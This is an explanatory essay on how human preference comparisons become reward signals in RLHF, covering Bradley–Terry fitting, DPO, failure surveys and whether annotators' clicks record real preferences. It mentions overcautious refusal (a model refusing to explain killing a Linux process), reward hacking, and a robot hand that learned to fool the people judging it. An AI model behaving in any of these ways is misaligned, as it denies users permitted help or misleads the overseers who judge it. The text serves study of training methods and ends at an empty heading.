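# Conceptual problems in treating human preference data as a reward signal for AI training

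## How human comparisons become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It is best known as a late stage in training chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the assistant towards responses that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success, such as writing a good summary or refusing a request tactfully.

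The procedure treats a choice as evidence of a preference, assigns the preference a number, combines many people's numbers into one, and trains a model to maximise the result. Developers hope that the outcome also benefits people. Economists, psychologists and philosophers were debating most of these steps long before language models existed, and they have settled few of the debates.

### From a prompt to a trained model

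A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This makes it better at continuing a text than at answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only this training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

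To get from one to the other, developers first show the model many questions with good answers and train it to imitate them. Comparisons come in after that:

1. The current model, or a mix of models, writes two responses to a prompt.
2. An annotator (a person, paid or simply a user, who judges model outputs) reads both and marks one as better. Each such record is a comparison.
3. Developers train a reward model on the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and training pushes that number higher for the marked response than for the other one.
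4. The assistant writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each response as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more probable. At this stage the assistant goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

Training uses a reward model because people are too slow to score everything themselves. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of trial and error, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged it far too expensive to have a person score all of that. A reward model that predicts the person's judgments can score as many responses as the algorithm needs, including ones nobody has compared.

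Each comparison provides little information. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce the grades to a win or loss before training. Meta kept a measure of how strongly annotators preferred the winner when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. The winning response only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

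*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) documents the procedure in unusual detail. The OpenAI team hired annotators to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and collected 64,832 comparisons. The researchers trained the annotators closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. On a subset of the comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

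People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on comparisons, to the human-written originals in 61% of cases. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the result by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of a larger model trained on comparisons, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the human ones about 65% of the time. These results came from another round of human comparisons, so they are good evidence that the pipeline produces what such annotators pick, but they don't show whether those picks are the right target.

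### The Bradley–Terry model

Even the people who designed the summarisation task disagreed about one comparison in four. A reward model therefore has to get from divided choices to definite scores, and for this nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of an annotator choosing $A$ over $B$ is

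$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds, and the more $A$'s score exceeds the other, the closer its chance of winning comes to 1. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

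Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all the comparisons. This loss is close to zero when the reward model already puts the chosen response well ahead, and it grows large when the reward model has the order wrong.

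Take one prompt and 100 annotators, of whom 75 choose $A$ and 25 choose $B$. Let $d$ be the score gap $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$. The average loss is $-0.75 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.25 \ln(1-\sigma(d))$, and its slope works out at $\sigma(d) - 0.75$. The loss is therefore lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.75$, which means

$$d = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

The data determine only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 101.10 and 100, so developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon's team set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

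The formula also gives the reward model predictions for pairs that nobody has judged. Suppose $B$ beats a third response, $C$, by the same 75 to 25. The score gaps add up to $2\ln 3 = \ln 9$, so the predicted share for $A$ over $C$ is 90%. If people split 60 to 40 on that pair, no set of three scores can match all three results.

The usual reading treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts, such as the 25 choices of $B$ here, as noise around a shared truth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When people really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to taking a vote. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often an option beats the others on average.

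### Raising the score, within limits

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply train the policy to get the highest score possible. They hold it back, because the reward model has only seen text of a certain kind and its scores mean little elsewhere. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

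averaged over prompts. Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the policy writes, and it equals zero when the two models agree. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned.

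This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few lines of algebra, which Lambert sets out in full, turn the objective for one prompt into $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best available policy is $\pi^*$ itself. In words: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by an exponential of the score, and rescale. Real training moves the weights of a network in small steps and only approximates this.

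If $A$ and $B$ are the only possible responses and the 75-to-25 vote gives a score gap of $\ln 3$, then under the formula, training multiplies the odds of $A$ against $B$ by $3^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds of A multiplied by | A's probability, starting from 50% | A's probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 99.98% |

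If the starting model gives both responses equally often, then at $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the split among the annotators. At $\beta = 0.1$, with the same split, the policy almost never gives $B$. The share of people who like a response can therefore differ greatly from the share of the time the trained model gives it, depending on the $\beta$ that engineers choose. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors that look small in the reward model can become large in the policy.

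### Direct preference optimisation

The closed-form solution also makes it possible to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues worked this out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Solve the formula for $\pi^*$ for the score instead, and it gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, because it is the same for both responses and only the difference counts. What remains is a loss that involves the policy's own probabilities and no other model's scores:

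$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Developers can minimise this directly on the stored comparisons, without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still performs slightly better in controlled tests, though many developers accept the difference for convenience.

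Conceptually, little has changed. The score is now a ratio of probabilities inside the policy, but the method still assumes that choices follow a logistic function of the difference in scores. For the 75-to-25 vote, its optimum is the same as the one in the table above. Some later methods, such as Identity Preference Optimization, move away from the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Where the method came from

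Earlier researchers had trained simple agents on human ratings, but the modern method dates from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of these comparisons, though it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that movement by hand.

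The paper calls preferences "generated by" a reward function if a person prefers one clip to another whenever the first clip's rewards add up to more than the second's. Most of the tasks had a true reward, since the game or simulator had its own scoring, and the team could test the trained agent against it. The backflip had no such score, so they could only watch the videos. Summaries and advice have no built-in score either.

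They also assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, reasoning that the human error rate never falls to zero, however obvious the comparison. With this assumption, a 75-to-25 vote implies a score gap of $\ln 3.5$, about 1.25, instead of the 1.10 given by the plain formula.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, and the summarisation work followed in 2020. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow a broad range of written instructions. Its developers wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that their technique "uses human preferences as a reward signal to fine-tune our models". They used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods,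 with small changes to how it collected data.

### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Developers now train models on several other signals alongside human comparisons. The largest new one is the checkable reward, where a program tests whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs, and the result serves directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from late 2024, was trained on roughly a million preference pairs and then briefly on about 10,000 checkable prompts. By contrast, most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, in 2025, used reasoning problems with checkable answers, and reward models trained on preferences were used at the end to refine general behaviour. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, nine of them for Kimi K3, and merging their skills into one model. Lambert, who surveys these recipes, describes preference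 training as now largely a matter of style, together with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

AI models now do much of the comparing. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle. AI judgements are appealing because they cost less than a cent each, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. Some preference data now involve no judging. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, the developers took the "chosen" responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "rejected" ones from a model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that a dependable difference in quality is what matters for learning.

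A related technique gives the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. If a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric may require exactly five, each from a different culture, and include more subjective criteria such as engaging language. The response's score on the rubric is the reward.

Laboratories also write general documents describing how a model should behave. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024 and has trained reasoning models to consult its written policies. Anthropic released a new version of its constitution for Claude alongside Claude Opus 4.5. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, has said that the document guides supervised training. Lambert considers it a major unknown how much effort any company puts into making its models follow such a document.

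Outsiders do not know what share of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people, though Lambert thinks large projects probably still need some human data. The exact share makes only a limited difference to the conceptual questions. When an AI judge replaces the human annotator, its comparisons usually go into the same kind of reward model or the same direct loss. A rubric avoids the Bradley–Terry fit, but a person or model still has to decide which criteria count and how much.

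### Choice, preference, utility, reward and welfare

Suppose an annotator reads two answers to a question about back pain and clicks on answer A. This involves five different things that people usually fail to distinguish when they talk about "human preferences."

The annotator's click is a *choice*, made at a particular moment between two options on a screen. A *preference* is the attitude of regarding A as better than B, or wanting it more, whether or not anyone offers the pair. When people are asked about this attitude, their answer is a stated preference, which can differ from what they would choose in real life. Some behavioural economists doubt that any such attitude lies behind people's choices. Lambert explains that, on their view, "preference" may be a convenient label for a mixture of habits, social norms and feelings of duty.

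*Utility* is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an option. A ranking alone doesn't supply this number because it gives only the order of the options. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences among gambles can give more information than a ranking. If a person's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Whether those numbers also measure how good the outcomes are for the person is still disputed.

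A *reward* is the number that a training algorithm adjusts a model's behaviour to increase. The term comes from experiments on animal learning, and a reward doesn't require a person with preferences. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. In the back pain example, the reward is the reward model's score for an answer minus the penalty for drift.

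*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. If an answer gets someone to a doctor in time, that person is better off, whichever answer the annotator chose. The standard pipeline doesn't measure welfare. The answer affects the user, while the annotator is often a contractor who will never meet the user and has only the two texts to go on.

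## What surveys of human feedback count as failures

The gap between what annotators choose and what benefits users is one of many known problems with RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists 23. Ten concern the human feedback, five the reward model, six the policy, and two the joint training of the reward model and the policy. The survey classifies each problem as either tractable or fundamental. The reward model, which turns human choices into numbers, has the highest share of fundamental problems, at four out of five.

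### The annotator in the formula

The survey begins by writing down the picture of feedback that most RLHF work takes for granted:

$$\text{feedback} = f(H, z, \varepsilon), \qquad z \sim \pi.$$

The model in training, $\pi$, produces an example $z$, such as a pair of responses. A human $H$ gives feedback that depends on the human, the example and random noise $\varepsilon$. The formula assumes a single human whose desires fit some reward function.

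Casper and colleagues consider this picture wrong in several ways and propose a replacement:

$$\text{feedback} = f\big(v(\pi, z),\, H_2,\, c_2\big), \qquad z \sim s(\pi, H_1, c_1).$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are people drawn from a population. $H_1$ may help produce the example, for instance by chatting with the model, and $H_2$ judges it. The function $s$ describes how the example is produced, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the circumstances on each occasion, and $v$ is what the judge sees, which may be less than the full situation.

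This formula replaces the noise term with the judge's identity, the circumstances and what the screen showed. A standard reward model receives none of these, so they are hidden context, which affects the judgement but is missing from the data. The 25 annotators who chose response $B$ in the earlier vote may have been tired, seen a badly formatted page, or wanted something different from the other 75. The first formula does not distinguish between these cases.

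### Tractable and fundamental problems

Under the survey's criterion, a problem is fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, and tractable if developers can address it by doing RLHF better.

One tractable problem is that annotators may not see enough to judge accurately, and a better view would help. In an experiment that the survey describes, people watched two-dimensional images of a robotic hand and judged its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between them and the object instead of moving towards it, and they couldn't tell the difference. Recruitment is another tractable problem, since a company can change how it selects annotators. OpenAI selected annotators partly for agreement with its own researchers, and it reported that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were between 25 and 34.

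Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of the task itself as a fundamental problem. They cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people who checked a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also list the limits of comparisons as fundamental. Suppose annotators always value responses of type $A$ at 1. They value type $B$ at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the other 60% and value it at 0. Then $A$ wins 60% of the comparisons, although annotators value $B$ at 4 on average. A Bradley–Terry fit puts $A$'s reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ above $B$'s. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that starts at even odds would end up giving $A$ about 98% of the time.

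Casper and colleagues call their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and in places it is hard to apply. They count mistakes by tired annotators as tractable and a reward model that generalises badly as fundamental. Both problems can be reduced, the second by better sampling, but neither can be eliminated, because annotators will always make some mistakes and no finite sample can cover everything a deployed model will encounter. The fundamental list also includes the claim that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, but the survey's appendix treats this as a limit on AI alignment in general. The label therefore covers limits of attention, money, data and the idea of a single score, and a developer would have to respond to each differently.

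### Costs, rewards and preferences

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) looks for the origin of such problems in the fields that RLHF combined. One tradition starts with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh a good or an evil by its probability. It continues through Jeremy Bentham, who thought everything in life could be weighed, to Frank Ramsey's quantitative treatment of belief and preference in 1931. The other comes from control engineering, where Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s how to compute the best sequence of decisions when the goal is already expressed as a formula.

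On this account, three different kinds of thing came to fill the same role in the mathematics. A *cost* is a quantity an engineer writes down, such as the energy a machine uses during a run, and it usually has a clear best value. A *reward* is a signal from a game or simulator, which returns the same number whenever the agent takes the same action in the same situation. A *preference* belongs to a person, and it can change over time or depend on who else is present and how the screen is laid out. In a post on his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert says the problem becomes looser with each step from costs to rewards to preferences, until the trained systems are "less of solutions and more of best-attempts".

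Lambert and colleagues number ten premises behind the combination. They call four of them assumptions, because the theoretical literature states them openly, and six presumptions, because practitioners rely on them implicitly. The main ones are:

- Human preferences and goals exist (Assumption 1), and all of them can be quantified and measured (Assumption 2).
- A higher reward corresponds to better behaviour (Assumption 3), and reward-maximising solutions exist (Assumption 4).
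- Preferences that shift with time and context do not make the reward a worse target (Presumption 2).
- Pairwise comparisons can serve as a basis for human values (Presumption 3).
- One model can represent many users by aggregating and comparing their utilities (Presumption 4).
- The only preferences in the model come from the data collected for the purpose (Presumption 5).

Assumption 4 causes little trouble in practice, because once developers freeze the reward model, it is a fixed function, and the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the best policy exactly. But that policy is best by the reward model's scores, so whether it is best by human preferences depends on Assumption 3, which is less secure. Developers train the reward model to predict comparisons and then use it to steer a policy, a discrepancy Lambert calls objective mismatch.

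Presumption 5 is easy to overlook. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it inherits patterns from that model's training text. Casper and colleagues warn that if confident phrasing and correct answers are correlated in that text, the reward model can learn to reward confidence itself.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is the usual justification for representing preferences by one number. It assumes that a person can compare any two options (completeness), has no circular preferences (transitivity), and treats mixtures of gambles consistently (continuity and independence). Lambert argues in the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions.

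Of these four complaints, only circularity directly contradicts one of the conditions. Someone looking for a flat weighs several dimensions, such as rent, size and light, but may still rank every flat consistently. Someone whose taste changes over a year may be consistent on any given day. Drift is still a problem, because a comparison collected in March may no longer describe the same person's preferences in November.

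### Helpful, honest and harmless

Annotators also need to know what "better" means. Many developers have used three criteria, helpful, honest and harmless, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021 as simple and memorable. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) examines these criteria from a sociotechnical standpoint, studying the technology together with the people and institutions around it.

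The first failure that surveys of human feedback list is that the criteria are vague and developers left them vague. In one Anthropic project, the researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The criteria also conflict. An overly cautious model may refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. A comparison can only show which of two responses is less harmful, so the preferred response may still be harmful.

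Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that annotators, even when they are globally diverse, have an incentive to rate according to the values they expect their largely American or Western employers to want. Users rarely learn who the annotators were or what instructions they had. The critics also cite what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson called the curse of flexibility, meaning that software can do so many things that nobody can state everything it should and should not do. They conclude that technical work alone cannot achieve value alignment, and they recommend smaller models for limited purposes and public deliberation about the requirements.

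The observation about employees is directly relevant to preference data because it explains why a recorded preference may be a guess about what someone else wants. The impossibility argument is less specific, since it rests on the diversity of human values and the endless variety of situations, which would be just as much of a problem for a written constitution or a committee of ethicists. It is a reason to reject any claim that alignment is complete, but it doesn't settle how much better one method is than another.

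### What later surveys changed

More recent surveys focus more on what the training data are supposed to measure. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, treat RLHF as an estimation problem. They ask whose preferences developers are modelling and how reliably, which comparisons to collect, and how errors spread once training maximises the score. They see the main statistical difficulty as deciding what to estimate, which could be an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a separate utility for each user, or some robust compromise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the prior question of whether the recorded answers are preferences at all.

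*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, makes a weaker claim than the 2023 list. It treats divergence between the score and the real target as a possibility to measure in each case, and recommends judging each training method separately. Casper and colleagues disagree with this less than their heading suggests. They write there that optimising an imperfect reward "leads to reward hacking", meaning the policy exploits flaws in the reward, but in their appendix they claim only that this will always be a possibility.

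AI judges have also changed the list of failures. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that when a language model labels the comparisons, the resulting preferences come from that model and the principles its developers wrote, rather than from a sample of people. This removes annotator fatigue from the list but makes it harder to say whose preferences the reward represents.

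### The defence from usefulness

Much of this criticism assumes that RLHF is meant to capture human values. Lambert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences* describes actual practice more modestly as "empirical alignment", in which developers use RLHF to improve performance on specific skills and don't measure how well the result matches particular values.

The chapter's opening example fits this defence. The reader has to choose the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. Nobody can look up the answer. If most readers enjoy one poem more, that is most of what there is to find out, so their choice is close to being the target itself. Among the critics, Casper and colleagues credit RLHF with letting people convey goals that they could not write as a formula, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues do not question that it has improved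 language models in various ways.

The defence applies less well when annotators judge style and substance together. An annotator who compares two answers about back pain makes one choice based on tone, length, accuracy and medical advice, and the reward model turns that choice into one number. A developer who wants only the tone gets the rest as well. Lambert also points out that outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects its annotators' instructions, so they cannot easily confirm that preference training affects only style.

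### Three kinds of failure

The split between tractable and fundamental problems reflects how hard each is for RLHF. Failures in the steps from choice to welfare are more usefully sorted by what would happen if a developer could collect unlimited comparisons. Some would disappear, some would require a different model of the annotator, and some would remain even with a perfect model. This sorting excludes problems that can arise even when the reward is entirely correct, such as unstable training or vulnerability to attack.

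Some of the failures are errors that more or better data would fix, such as careless clicks, a skewed choice of prompts and a malicious annotator. If 75 of 100 people choose $A$, the standard error of that share is about 4.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 people it falls to 0.43. Choosing comparisons carefully also yields more information for the same budget. By Liu, Shi and Sun's formula, a comparison on which people split evenly carries nearly three times as much information about the scores as one that goes 90 to 10, other things being equal. Casper and colleagues call the trade-off between cost and quality fundamental, but it belongs in this group too, since it is a matter of budget.

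**Wrong models of the annotator.** If the model of the annotator is wrong, more data make the wrong answer more precise. In the example with values of 1 and 10, a million comparisons would confirm that $A$ wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model would still treat that frequency as a difference in quality. More data also average out annotators' random errors but not the errors they share. If most annotators miss the same mistake in a summary, the reward model learns to reward it.

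*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) identifies a stronger assumption in common practice, that judgements are interchangeable across annotators, framings and contexts, so one annotation per pair is enough. Annotators' preferences also depend on what they believe about the model. For example, a short path along a cliff is the best route only if the robot never slips. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which researchers shifted people's preferences by changing their beliefs about what an agent could do.

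A richer model can fix some of these problems, but it adds its own assumptions. One popular extension gives each annotator a reliability number $k$ and sets the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ to $\sigma\big(k\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big)$. If the score gap is $\ln 3$, an annotator with $k = 1$ chooses $A$ 75% of the time, and one with $k = 2$ chooses it 90% of the time. Someone who sincerely holds the opposite view and chooses $B$ 75% of the time gets $k = -1$. Someone who shares the majority's values but mistakenly chooses $B$ equally often also gets $k = -1$, so the formula can't distinguish disagreement from error.

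**Category mistakes.** An early paper by Leike and colleagues, which Lambert and colleagues quote, described learning rewards from people as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there is enough feedback. But no quantity of feedback settles what the feedback is for. Suppose 100 annotators judge whether a joke is too offensive for an assistant to tell, and 70 say that it is. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that they might have:

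- As an *extension* of the designers, they try to judge as the designers would, and the designers may overrule all 70.
- As *evidence* about a fact, their votes may be mistaken. As evidence about what the community thinks, the split of 70 to 30 is itself the finding, and the 30 have made no error.
- As an *authority*, a representative group decides the matter, and the developer has reason to comply even while disagreeing.

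Asking 10,000 people would measure the percentage precisely but wouldn't settle which of these roles annotators should play. The choice matters because guessing what the employer wants is correct if annotators are acting as an extension of the designers, but spoils the data if they are supposed to report community opinion. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each.

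Inferring that an answer is beneficial because people approve of it is the same sort of category mistake. Rawat argues, in economists' terms, that preference optimisation is welfare analysis only if the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning an account of what lies behind the choices. Without that account, even perfect knowledge of which answer annotators would pick does not establish that the answer is beneficial.

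Some entries on the 2023 list belong under two headings. Using a single reward for a diverse society is partly a modelling error, because it treats disagreement as noise. A developer can avoid this error by modelling the groups separately, but someone must still decide which group's score to maximise.

| Step | Assumption | How it can fail | What more comparisons would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| From choice to preference | The annotator has a preference and the click reports it | Someone without an opinion still has to click | Add more clicks of the same kind |
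| From one judgement to another | All annotators answer the same question | One judges accuracy, another politeness | Measure the mixture more precisely |
| From preference to quantity | How often a response wins shows how much better it is | A small, obvious advantage beats a large one that people overlook | Confirm who wins more often |
| From quantity to reward | A higher score means a better response, even for unfamiliar text | Confident mistakes score well | Help where annotators can spot the mistakes |
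| From many people to one score | One number can stand for people who disagree | The minority counts as noise | Show how large the minority is |
| From preference to welfare | What annotators pick is good for users | A soothing answer delays a visit to the doctor | Little, unless someone records what happened to the user |

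## Whether an annotator's choice records a preference

Developers who train a reward model treat an annotator's click on response A as a sign that the annotator preferred A. In a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before using the click for anything else. They say the usual reading of annotation data assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the truth. Researchers have argued at length about how to combine answers, but even a reward model tailored to one annotator's taste is of little use if that annotator would have clicked on the other response a day later.

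In the paper's notation, annotator $a$ has a latent preference about item $x$ that takes one of three values: 1 for A, 0 for B, or $\varnothing$ for no preference at all. Developers never observe this value. They record a response $r_a(x,c)$, where $c$ stands for circumstances such as the date, the wording and the order on the screen. One response can't distinguish a real preference for A from a $\varnothing$ that happened to come out as a click on A. The way round this is to ask the same person about the same items under different circumstances and count the matches:

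$$\text{consistency}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1) = r_a(x,c_2)\big].$$

The sum is over the set $X$ of repeated items, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For scores out of 100, the team counts a difference of up to about 15 points as a match. What the test can detect depends on which circumstance changes between $c_1$ and $c_2$.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect most annotators to have a real preference for a response that is plainly better than the other. They are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice.

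### Answers without opinions

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Gradual changes of mind are unlikely to explain this, because they would have made the second interview a better predictor of someone's final answer than the first, and Converse found that the two predicted it equally well.

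Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random, as if tossing a coin. If a share $h$ holds an opinion, the share who repeat their answer is $h + (1-h)/2$, so if 65% repeat their answer, $h$ is 30%. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, and Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on it. The model fitted the other questions less well. In a 1970 essay, he called the random answers non-attitudes.

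Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews reanalyses of the same interviews by two other political scientists, Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, who concluded that people had stable attitudes and that poor questions made their answers vary. Converse replied that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions, so a question can work well for some people and fail for others. Smith thinks both sides separated attitudes from non-attitudes too sharply, because the difference is one of degree. That seems a better description of annotators too, many of whom may have a half-formed view of a chatbot's tone.

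The test for non-attitudes follows Converse's method: repeat the item after some time and change nothing else.

### Preferences formed while answering

A person can also give steady answers that depend on how the question is asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each. One pair, which Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe, offered a 97% chance of winning \$4 or a 31% chance of winning \$16, each with a small loss otherwise. The bets are worth almost the same on average, \$3.85 and \$3.93. People who chose the safer bet often later put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while choosing between bets doesn't draw attention to that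 amount in the same way.

A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how stable such a reversal can be. A student chose a near-certain win of 400 points over a long shot at 1,600 points all three times he was asked. He bid 400 for the safe bet each time, but 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. Each method consistently favoured the same bet, so a retest would not have revealed the conflict, which appears only when someone compares his choices with his bids.

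The wording of a question can also change which option people prefer. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred saving 200 out of 600 lives for certain to taking a gamble. When the same certain outcome was described as 400 deaths, most people preferred the gamble. Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking of the options and build a preference from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference, and they test for it by asking an equivalent question in different words or another format.

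*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared two ways of collecting human judgments of chatbot answers. People scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, in a separate task, picked the better of two or called them equal. The scores and the picks matched in only 41% of 500 comparisons. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the tasks, but in 14% of all comparisons the answer with the higher score was the one people rejected when choosing between the two. These reversals made up about a third of the comparisons in which both tasks produced a winner. Different people may have done the two tasks, so some of the mismatch could be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

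The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's scores and another on its picks, then used each to select the best of 64 responses from the same language model. When people evaluated the results by picking between outputs, using the reward model trained on picks raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, while using the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on picks and 5 for the model trained on scores.

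### Faults in the form

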